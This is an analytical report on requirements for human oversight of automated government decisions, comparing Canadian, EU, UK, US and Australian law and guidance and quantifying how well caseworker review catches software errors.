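| Review by outside experts | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
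| Explanation | General, published | Individual, when the department denies a benefit or service | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with a check on completion |
| Human role | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | Human makes the final decision | Human makes the final decision |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

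The claimant whose payments stopped would get an explanation at either Level II or Level III, which would have to cover the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output, and the main factors behind the decision. At Level II, however, the software could have stopped the payments without a caseworker.

At Level III, the caseworker had to make the final decision, and the process had to include specific points for human intervention. The department also had to train staff to review, explain and oversee the system. But the text set no minimum time for each file and no maximum caseload, so a caseworker could spend ten seconds on each of the 10,000 files and still make the final decision on all of them.

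The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, came closer to requiring a check. At Levels III and IV, people would review the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, and could override them. Departments would document complaints, unexpected impacts and overrides, and use them to find and fix problems. An auditor could use those records to test whether reviewers were catching errors. For example, if the benefits software was 94 percent accurate and the caseworker had overridden none of its 10,000 recommendations, roughly 600 wrong recommendations would have gone through.

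The Government of Canada describes the changes it adopted in June 2025 in general terms, including stronger accountability for senior officials and better testing and monitoring. According to the government's May 2026 page for the assessment tool, human involvement still increases with the impact level.

The directive's 2023 text also allowed the Treasury Board to respond to non-compliance with any measure it considered appropriate under the Financial Administration Act. The 2024 draft left out that section and made the government's chief information officer responsible for monitoring implementation and recommending actions to departments. The draft thus proposed to remove consequences, the part of accountability that the literature reviews found weakest.

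### What would count as evidence

Three other frameworks apply more widely than Canada's. One way to compare them is to ask what evidence would show that the agency had met its duty to have caseworkers supervise the software's recommendations.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an accountability framework for AI in 2021. It covers governance, data, performance and monitoring, and one of its practices is to develop procedures for human supervision. Because the framework is meant for auditors, it also includes questions to ask and procedures for answering them, such as examining documents and interviewing officials. An auditor using it at the benefits agency would probably start with the written procedure for supervision, but could then ask the caseworker how long it takes to review a file.

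The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body, released its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Organisations adopt it voluntarily. The framework has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), each divided into outcomes. One outcome is that the organisation has defined, assessed and documented its processes for human oversight. An organisation might meet this outcome with a written procedure and a note that somebody had assessed it. Since NIST does not certify organisations, the organisation could judge for itself whether this was enough.

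ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers an organisation's management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles and routines that control how it uses the technology. An outside body can certify an organisation against the standard. It would examine which controls the organisation had chosen and why, along with records of internal audits and management reviews. Certification is more demanding than self-assessment, but the certifier largely checks whether the organisation follows its own procedures. If the benefits agency's procedure requires only that a caseworker approve each recommendation, 10,000 approvals could count as evidence that the procedure works.

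None of the three frameworks sets a standard for how many errors a human reviewer must catch. The agency could check how well the caseworker catches errors by planting recommendations it knows to be wrong among the real ones and counting how many the caseworker rejects. The frameworks allow this test but don't require it.

### Policies across governments and across a system's life

The Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Open Government Partnership gathered more than 40 policies from over 20 national and local governments for *Algorithmic Accountability for the Public Sector* (2021). Besides impact assessments, the policies included statements of principle, bans and moratoria, transparency rules, audits, independent oversight bodies, rights to a hearing or appeal, and conditions on procurement. Most were too recent for there to be much evidence of whether they worked. The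 three organisations concluded that binding law and clear institutional incentives help governments carry out such policies consistently.

Public registers of AI systems are one form of transparency. Canada's first version compiles existing sources, including impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests. The public can learn from such a register that a system exists, but the register can only be as informative as its sources. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a critical study of the register, cites research showing that a system's outputs are often not enough to analyse accountability, particularly where its behaviour depends on undocumented workflows and constraints. A register could easily omit details such as a caseworker's monthly quota of files.

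In 2025 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, published a report on benefits systems that extends human oversight across a system's whole life. At the benefits agency, the caseworker would share oversight duties with the official who decides whether to buy the software, the one who sets the score at which payments stop, and the one who monitors the results. This makes sense because a badly chosen threshold affects every borderline claim. But it also divides responsibility among more people, which could worsen the problem of many hands unless the agency records who decided what.

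### Paperwork, or a record to hold against the agency

One objection to impact assessments is that organisations write their own. The benefits agency wants to use the software, and the staff who answer the questions probably work for the person who wants to launch it. They know which answers lead to stricter requirements. They may also lose interest once the form is complete, since Gagua and colleagues found that some organisations put documentation ahead of action.

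Canada has outside experts check the form. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells reviewers to begin by checking the department's answers against the available information and confirming the impact level. If they find discrepancies that require a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. Reviewers normally need at least five years' relevant experience, and the guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review. The department publishes the report, or a plain-language summary, before the system launches.

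Peer review should catch careless answers and some dishonest ones, but it has gaps. The department selects the reviewers and may pay them, although the guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest and asks departments to manage it. Reviewers rely heavily on the department's documents, do not have to reproduce the system's outputs, and get access to the model only "where possible". They finish before launch, so they never see a caseworker working through a real queue of claims. A Level I system needs no peer review, so if a department's answers wrongly place a system at that level, no peer reviewer has to check them.

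Defenders of impact assessments reply that even a self-serving document is useful, because it creates a record that others can use against the organisation. The Canadian form includes the name of the senior official responsible for the programme, the reasons for automation and the expected performance. Suppose the benefits agency writes that caseworkers examine every recommendation before stopping a payment, and its logs later show an average of ten seconds per file. A tribunal or journalist could point to a false public statement. If the agency had published nothing, it could say afterwards that it had only intended a quick check.

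This reply is convincing where the agency has made a specific claim, but much less so where it has only confirmed that a safeguard exists, since an audit trail may record only approvals. The reply also depends on someone with power reading the assessment and comparing it with what happened. Outside examiners have begun to check how often organisations complete these documents and whether they are accurate, and their results matter more here than the wording of the forms.

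The forms could still cover more. The Government of Canada's description of its tool mentions audit trails, reasons for decisions and appeals, but not the workload of the people who review recommendations. If departments had to compare those people's workload with their capacity on the form, as Chaturvedi and colleagues recommend, the peer reviewer could object to an impossible workload before the software stopped anyone's payments.

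## What laws and official guidance require of human overseers

Documentation rules such as Canada's give little detail on how a person should check a system, but some laws and official guidance are more specific. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents on how people should oversee the algorithms that governments use: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court decisions about risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. Green sorted them by the principle each one stressed most.

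| Approach | Documents | Example | What it would mean at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict solely automated decisions | 20 | The EU's data protection law | A caseworker takes part, or the claimant gets extra rights |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | Policy on a child-welfare score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | The caseworker may depart from the recommendation |
| Demand meaningful human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | The caseworker has the knowledge and power to disagree |

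The documents in the first group are all laws or bills. Kenya's and South Africa's prohibit solely automated decisions by default, while Brazil's allows them but protects the people affected. Green counts twelve that include a right to human intervention after a decision is made, which lets someone ask a person to review it.

Ten of the 14 documents on discretion concern the American risk scores, and many of them came from organisations that sold or used the tools. Allegheny County, for example, told the public that its supervisors had full discretion over which reports of child neglect to investigate.

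None of the seven documents that demand meaningful input defines it precisely, but Green finds three common elements. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the system, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the output.

The counts apply only to the documents Green found through news stories, academic papers, vendors' material and searches for legislation, not to all the world's laws. The survey also predates the final text of the EU's AI Act, but the three approaches are still a good guide to current law, and most newer texts combine at least two of them.

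### Green's objections and alternative

Green's first criticism of these policies is that the evidence does not support them. An agency can easily avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a caseworker who clicks "approve". A right to review afterwards puts the burden on a claimant who has already lost money and may not know that the right exists. Letting people override the algorithm does not reliably help either, since experiments and court records suggest that they often do so in the wrong cases. Judges in several American jurisdictions, for instance, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants. Explanations meant to make human input meaningful can make people trust a wrong output more.

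Some evidence does suggest that people can sometimes oversee algorithms. Green cites a study in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But a policy that assumes people can do this still needs evidence from the place where it will apply.

The second criticism is that human oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable and shifts blame to junior staff. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the companies behind the system also blamed its operators. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and police leaders had chosen to use it. Green also describes how Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion".

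In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this circular, because a score that cannot change any sentence has no purpose. This objection is slightly overstated, since a score that makes no difference in one case could still be useful in others. However, the court did rely on discretion without asking whether judges could recognise a wrong score.

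Better oversight would only partly answer the second criticism. If a system is unjust even when accurate, as critics say of police facial recognition, a skilled reviewer who corrects its errors makes the system harder to oppose.

Green proposes that an agency be required to justify both the system and its human oversight before using either. It would first decide whether the system crosses a red line, meaning that no safeguard could make its use acceptable. It would then consider how much individual judgement the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision requires a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it requires little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the decision-making. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if tests show that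 it improves their decisions.

The tests would start with laboratory experiments on members of the public, because these are quick and cheap, and then continue with practitioners. The benefits agency might give caseworkers old claims with known correct answers, some with the software's recommendations and some without, and compare the results. It would also need a plan for monitoring caseworkers after launch.

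The agency would then publish its justification and could not use the system until the public or an elected body approved it. Green suggests adapting existing procedures. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology, and US federal agencies publish proposed rules and respond to comments on them.

This proposal puts the burden of proof on the people who want the software, which seems right. It would be slow, though, and a popular crackdown on benefit fraud might win approval despite poor test results. The agency would also run its own tests, so it would have the same reason to judge itself leniently as when it fills in an impact assessment. But it would have to produce a figure for how many errors its caseworkers catch. Green found no policy that required an agency to test people and an algorithm together before launch.

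### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, as stopping someone's benefits would. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented.

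An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

The article does not specify what the human must understand or how much time they should have. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities partly address this. They require the human role to be more than "a token gesture", and the reviewer must be competent, have the authority to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. A caseworker who sees only a score would not meet these requirements, even with full authority to reject it. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a tool from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), draws on these guidelines.

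*Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) confirms that Article 22 does not apply to a decision with meaningful human intervention. The claimant then has no right under that article to have a person look at the decision again, although ordinary appeals and other data protection rights remain. The benefits agency therefore has a strong reason to call its caseworker's role meaningful. The claimant would have to argue that the role was not meaningful, usually without access to the records that would prove it.

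### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it on 5 February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D, which Parliament had passed in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

Article 22A puts the regulators' test into law. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Article 22D allows the government to specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, so the standard could become stricter or looser without a new Act.

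Article 22B keeps strict limits on significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation can fully automate such decisions only with explicit consent, or where a contract or law provides the basis and there is also a substantial public interest. For most other data, an organisation with an ordinary legal basis may now automate a significant decision, but it must provide the safeguards in Article 22C: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention on request, and a way to contest the result.

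If the benefits agency is in the UK and the claimant's file contains only income and savings, the software could stop the payments by itself, as long as the claimant could then get a person to intervene. The stricter rule would apply if the software used a doctor's letter in the file. So in routine cases the first human check can come after the harm, and only if the claimant asks for it. The new articles don't specify what the person who responds must know, how long they should take or how independent they must be.

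### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The AI Act covers the overseer in much more detail. It applies to AI systems, not to software that only follows rules people wrote, and its oversight duties cover only *high-risk* systems. These include systems that public bodies use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. A 2026 regulation postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used for benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

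Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, which must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the overseer to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
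- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the benefits agency, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, suspend use if it identifies certain serious risks, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It may be fined for breaching these duties, but each EU country decides how far fines apply to public bodies.

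| Law | What the person must understand | What they must be able to do | What they must receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not stated; guidelines expect competence | Change the decision, according to the guidelines | Authority and all relevant data, according to the guidelines |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Not stated | Take a meaningful part, or intervene when someone asks | Not stated |
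| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's limits, its output and automation bias | Monitor, override and stop the system | Suitable tools from the provider; training, authority and support from the deployer |

None of the three laws mentions a maximum caseload. "Support" in Article 26 could reasonably include enough time, but an agency could also read it as access to a helpline. Article 14 requires the provider to enable oversight, so a provider could comply by supplying a clear screen, a good manual and a working stop button, even if caseworkers still missed most errors. Being aware of automation bias may not be enough to overcome it.

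The record-keeping rules have a similar gap. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, the Act requires logs that identify the people who verified each result. It has no equivalent requirement for benefits software, so those logs need not show when the caseworker opened and signed a file. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short for a claimant whose appeal takes eight months to reach a tribunal, unless another law requires the agency to keep them longer.

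Article 27 comes closest to Green's proposal. Before first using a high-risk system, a public body must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and describe how it will carry out human oversight. But it doesn't have to test whether the oversight works or ask an elected body to approve it.

### Inside the decision or outside it

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that Article 22 and Article 14 describe different jobs, though the two are often treated as versions of the same requirement. They compare a person in the loop to a gate that every decision must pass, and a person on the loop to a switch that can redirect the process.

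The wording of Article 22 suggests having a person approve each decision, since a decision that needs human approval is not *solely* automated. A caseworker who approves every file in ten seconds could therefore appear to satisfy it. Article 14 requires people to oversee the system "effectively". Baum and Laux take this to mean someone outside the normal chain of decisions who is prepared and able to intervene and substantially reduce the risks. They conclude that a capable person who monitors the system ("on the loop") may protect people better than a careless one who approves each decision ("in the loop").

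At the benefits agency, the caseworker is the gate, and the switch might be a supervisor who watches the totals and can suspend the software. A supervisor who monitors the software as it runs can still step in to help the current claimant, but reviewing the logs once a week can only improve later decisions. Baum and Laux also include people who set limits in advance, for example by forbidding the software to stop payments to anyone in hospital. Setting such limits may be the only practical control if a system acts too fast for anyone to follow.

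One person can both handle cases and oversee the process, but the roles conflict. A caseworker who must clear a queue is part of the process that an overseer should judge, and may be reluctant to report that the queue is the problem. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer at a higher level, or designing the system to show when a reviewer's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

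The distinction is useful, but it doesn't match the AI Act exactly. Article 14 mentions systems that make recommendations for people to decide on, which suggests that its drafters sometimes thought of the caseworker as the overseer. It also requires, with some exceptions, that two people confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it, which is plainly a gate. Baum and Laux say they do not aim to interpret the Act's terms. The contrast with the GDPR's Article 22 is also weaker in practice, because regulators already reject token human involvement and the UK has put the word "meaningful" into its law.

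### Colorado, California and Australia

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, delayed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027. It requires organisations to tell people when they use automated technology in important decisions. People who receive an adverse decision also get an explanation, a way to correct wrong data and an opportunity for human review after the decision, as in the UK.

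California's regulations under its consumer privacy law are more exact about what the human overseer must know and do. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the system's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use automated decision-making technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part that covers it.

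An auditor could check a real person against those conditions more easily than against the word "meaningful". But they work like human involvement under Article 22, in that a business that meets all of them falls outside the rules on automated decisions. A business that does not meet them must let consumers opt out of the technology unless an exception applies, such as offering an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The regulations cover businesses, so a public benefits agency would not have to follow them.

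Australia has no general law on what a human overseer must do, but it may get one. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the Attorney-General would lead federal work on regulating automated decisions. *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care as AI safety priorities* (Carolino, 2026) reported that the government's AI safety considerations in July included an automated decision-making framework.

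Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a private member's bill on 7 September 2026. According to an automated summary on OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) page, the bill would require federal bodies to assess risks, explain automated decisions and maintain human accountability. It would generally forbid them to automate discretionary judgements. The bill was still before parliament as of the page's date, and such bills seldom pass without government support.

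From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies if a computer program uses personal information to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Someone could learn from the policy that a program was involved, but the organisation does not have to assign a person to check the program.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist

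Guidance can cover the working conditions that laws leave out. The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, listed twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight in its 2025 briefing. One is that a system will hand difficult cases to a person. Software may not detect an unusual case, and even if it registers high uncertainty, it will stop only if somebody has designed it to.

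Another requirement is that anyone called an overseer must have real authority. In 2020 England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

The briefing also warns against using people to make up for a poor system. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments, and its suppliers relied on doctors to notice. Many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge its advice.

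In May 2026 the EDPS turned this analysis into a self-assessment form, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The first part covers any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people. It includes training on known failures, confidence scores beside outputs, and an investigation of root causes after something goes wrong, so that the institution does not just blame the operator. At least two people should independently oversee decisions with serious effects, and there should be a procedure for settling disagreements.

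The second part of the checklist covers operators with the authority to intervene. Their job description should explicitly state that they can override the system, and they should be able to halt it without fear of reprisal. Each operator should have a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks while overseeing the system. The institution should record and analyse all overrides, and regularly plant anomalies to test how quickly and accurately operators respond. It should also sample the decision logs at a defined rate, such as 10 percent.

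These items are much closer to what a caseworker needs than anything in Article 22, but the EDPS says the checklist is not a formal compliance test. An institution chooses its own workload limit, so it could satisfy that item with a limit of 500 files a shift.

The checklist also advises against launching a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm. This is sensible, but it partly conflicts with other official advice. Green notes that European and British data protection guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. So an agency may look at fault whether its caseworkers override the software rarely or often.

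Reviewers cannot tell from the number of overrides whether a caseworker is correcting the software's errors. If the benefits software makes 600 wrong recommendations in 10,000, a perfect caseworker would override those 600, or 6 percent. An incompetent caseworker could have the same override rate by overturning 600 correct recommendations and accepting all the wrong ones. That would result in 1,200 wrong decisions, twice as many as the software would have made alone.

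### The Dutch regulator's questions

The Dutch tool covers similar ground, but through questions that organisations answer themselves. The regulator consulted on a draft in March 2025. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that the completed guidelines followed that summer, organised around people, technology and design, process, and governance.

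The draft's questions about people concern what a reviewer can add to an algorithm's assessment. An algorithm might treat a payment as suspicious because of a misplaced comma, or flag a warehouse worker for arriving late on the morning of a dentist's appointment. A reviewer can correct such errors only with access to information the algorithm lacked and permission to use it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that if the reviewer cannot decide whether other factors matter, the decision may still count as solely automated. If no one person understands both the subject and the algorithm, it suggests using a team of reviewers.

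The questions about technology concern how the screen may influence the reviewer. A red risk score can suggest guilt before the reviewer has read anything. If files are listed alphabetically by city, people in Amsterdam might be investigated more often than people in Zoetermeer. To prevent routine approval, the agency could mix in some cases that the algorithm did not select, or have reviewers decide some cases before they see its output.

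Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says there is no ideal number of minutes for a review, because the time needed depends on the decision. It says an organisation should know how long reviewers usually take, how many assessments they make each day and whether they have a daily minimum. Its draft also distinguishes having formal authority from being able to use it in practice. In one example, a manager can see that a performance alert refers to the wrong employee, but nobody has explained how to change it in the system.

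The tool is mainly useful for showing what a regulator might ask when an organisation says that Article 22 does not apply. It is explicitly not a checklist, and an organisation could answer every question badly without breaching it.

This has already come up at the Dutch tax authority, which uses software to select people for closer examination. According to a paper from the Tweede Kamer (2025), the Dutch lower house, the regulator advised in 2024 that such selection needs no specific law under certain conditions. The software may only help officials decide whether to take steps such as asking questions, and the person must face no consequences until someone has meaningfully handled the case. The quality of the manual work therefore affects whether the selection is lawful as well as whether it is fair. In August 2025, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' letter *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*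 (2025) urged the tax authority to plan how it would test its selection tools against Article 22.

### What an inspector could verify

Some of what the laws and guidance call for leaves reliable records, but some happens only in the reviewer's mind. An inspector at the benefits agency could sort the main items roughly as follows.

| Item | Verifiable from records? | What to ask for | What would remain unknown |
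|---|---|---|---|
| Formal power to override | Yes | Job description, system permissions | Whether staff are afraid to use it |
| Ability to stop the system | Yes | Results of stop tests, past suspensions | Whether anyone would act under pressure |
| Workload limit | Yes | Shift quotas, number of files per person | Whether the limit is low enough |
| Time spent on each file | Partly | Times of opening and signing | Whether the caseworker was reading |
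| Training and understanding | Partly | Course material, attendance, test answers | Whether staff apply it to a live case |
| Use of all relevant information | Partly | Documents opened, written reasons | How much weight each document received |
| Correctness of overrides | Partly | Overrides and later re-examinations | The answer in cases nobody re-examined |
| Response to planted errors | Yes | Number planted and caught, response times | Performance on other kinds of error |
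| Sampling of logs | Yes | Sampling rule, findings, corrections | Anything the log did not capture |
| Awareness of automation bias | No | Training records at most | Whether the caseworker resists it |
| Independent judgement and good intentions | No | Targets and bonus rules, as indirect evidence | Why the caseworker agreed |

The easiest items to verify tend to concern permission and procedure. Planted errors are the main exception, because they measure whether the caseworker notices mistakes. If the agency planted 50 wrong recommendations and the caseworker rejected 30, the estimated detection rate would be 60 percent. Because the test is so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 74 percent. At those rates, roughly 160 to 320 of the 600 real errors would get through.

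That estimate would hold only if the planted errors were as hard to spot as the real ones. An invented claimant with an income of minus £4,000 would be too easy to spot. The agency would also have to remove planted cases before they affected anyone, which is simplest if the files are fictional. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends a similar exercise, which it calls mystery shopping, but warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. Staff who expect punishment for each missed error may start rejecting good recommendations to be safe, so the agency should also plant some correct recommendations.

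Sampling logs has a different weakness. A 10 percent sample of the agency's files would contain 1,000 decisions, about 60 of them based on wrong recommendations. The inspector would not find those 60 by checking that each file had a signature. Somebody would have to decide all 1,000 claims again without seeing the recommendations, which would take 167 hours at ten minutes each. For a complicated claim, even that might not establish the right answer.

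An inspector also depends on the evidence the agency has kept. The AI Act will require system logs and instructions for use, but planted-error results, workload quotas and override analyses are recommended only in non-binding guidance. If the agency has none of these, the inspector can still record that they are missing, interview the caseworkers and watch them work through a queue.

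## The conditions under which human review catches errors

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and proposes four conditions a person needs to do that reliably. The conditions apply to both overseers and case reviewers.

### What a reviewer needs

*Causal power* is the ability to change the system or its effects. A person working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone using software that rates university applicants may only need to be able to disregard a rating and report the problem to the provider. Sterz and colleagues don't count "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, as causal power. The benefits caseworker would have a pseudo-option if the payment system ignored every override.

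*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would lead to. This knowledge need not be perfect. The caseworker needs to see the payslip that contradicts the model's output, but doesn't need to understand the model.

Someone with *self-control* can choose any available course of action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can take away self-control, and so can monotonous work. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander.

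Finally, the person must have *fitting intentions*, meaning they want to reduce the risk. A racist overseeing university admissions could meet the other three conditions and still push down highly ranked applicants of colour. More ordinary conflicts can also arise. For example, a recruiter who must both hire the best candidates and check the software's ranking for unfairness may have to invite people who look weaker on paper.

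On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for the outcome. A caseworker allowed ten seconds a file lacks epistemic access and so is not morally responsible for the errors that get through, even after signing off on them. The manager who set the quota may be responsible instead. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading this as a legal definition.

People also seem to feel less responsible when they have no meaningful choice. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without such a choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. A reviewer who feels unconnected to the result may have less reason to check carefully, even if they are in fact responsible for it.

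Sterz and colleagues also list 16 factors that they expect to help or hinder oversight. Time pressure reduces epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power, because the chance to intervene may pass before the reviewer can act. Having to justify decisions can make reviewers more attentive. But if only overrides require a written report, a reviewer may avoid the report by approving an output they believe is wrong. The agency could reduce this imbalance by asking for reasons for some approvals too.

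An impossible workload may weaken both reviewers' self-control and their intentions. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran workshops in which four groups of three experts in computer science or psychology had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's weak points or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops were meant to improve interface design, so they didn't measure how many grading errors reviewers miss under such a deadline.

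The four conditions help diagnose a failing arrangement, but they don't establish when one is good enough. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it each setting requires. An agency could claim that its caseworker meets all four conditions without counting the errors the caseworker misses.

### From one reviewer to the whole arrangement

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Their framework, which came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from several disciplines, separates the *task layer*, where people and software do the work, from the *oversight layer*, where people monitor that work and intervene.

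They divide oversight further into at least three kinds. At the benefits agency, the caseworker who corrects a file does *real-time* oversight. An analyst who notices from monthly totals that the software is getting worse, and has the vendor retrain it, does *systemic* oversight. An officer who enforces the law and the contract does *compliance* oversight. These people have to pass reports to each other, because a caseworker who keeps seeing the same error cannot retrain the model.

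Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed that neither of two designated overseers might take responsibility. The trials suggest the template is practical, but they did not test whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

The framework also divides a successful check into five conditions. The relevant information must be available, and the reviewer must notice it and interpret it correctly. The reviewer must then be able and willing to act, and a workable intervention must exist. If any condition fails, the error gets through. As an invented example, if each condition is met five times out of six, given that the earlier ones were, the reviewer catches (5/6)^5 of the errors, or 40 percent. A reviewer who is fairly good at everything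 can therefore still miss most errors. Guaranteeing one condition, say by putting every payslip on the screen, raises the share caught only to 48 percent.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three goals for oversight, each more demanding than the one before. In *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. *Error detection* requires the person to identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them. *Synergy* requires the person to also leave good outputs alone, and to do both well enough that the person and system together outperform either one alone.

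### When review adds errors

Whether a reviewer leaves good outputs alone turns out to matter a great deal. Let *e* be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong, *s* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Assume that each decision has only two possible answers, such as paying or stopping a claim, so overriding a wrong output always gives the right one. Review then lowers the total number of errors only if

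s·e > f·(1 − e).

Suppose a newer version of the benefits software is 95 percent accurate, so 500 of its 10,000 recommendations are wrong. The caseworker catches 40 percent of the errors and wrongly overrides 3 percent of the correct recommendations. This fixes 200 errors but adds 285 new ones (3 percent of 9,500). The agency ends up with 585 wrong decisions, 85 more than if the caseworker had approved every recommendation unread.

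Correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to one, so the caseworker has far more opportunities to overturn a correct recommendation than to fix a wrong one. The same caseworker's review would be useful if the software made more mistakes.

| Software's error rate | Errors before review | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 297 | 357 |
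| 5% | 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 270 | 870 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 240 | 1,440 |

With these values of *s* and *f*, review starts to help when the software is wrong about 7 percent of the time. For review to help at a 5 percent error rate, the caseworker would have to catch more than 57 percent of the errors, or *f* would have to fall below 2.1 percent. In the five-step illustration, catching that many errors means making two of the steps perfect. The values of *s* and *f* are assumptions here, but experimenters have measured real ones.

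Telling caseworkers to be more suspicious could make things worse. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a *signal detection* task, in which people gather clues until the evidence seems strong enough to act on. The result depends on how well the clues separate wrong outputs from correct ones and on how much evidence the reviewer requires. A more suspicious caseworker requires less evidence, so *s* and *f* both rise.

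The textbook version of the theory assumes that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width for correct and wrong outputs. Then, if the caseworker became suspicious enough to catch 60 percent of the errors, they would also override about 8.5 percent of the correct recommendations, and the total number of errors would reach about 1,000. A caseworker of the same ability who was more reluctant to override, and caught only 20 percent of the errors, would override about 0.7 percent of the correct recommendations, leaving 464 errors, fewer than the software makes alone. To raise *s* without raising *f*, the agency has to give the caseworker better evidence, more time or more expertise.

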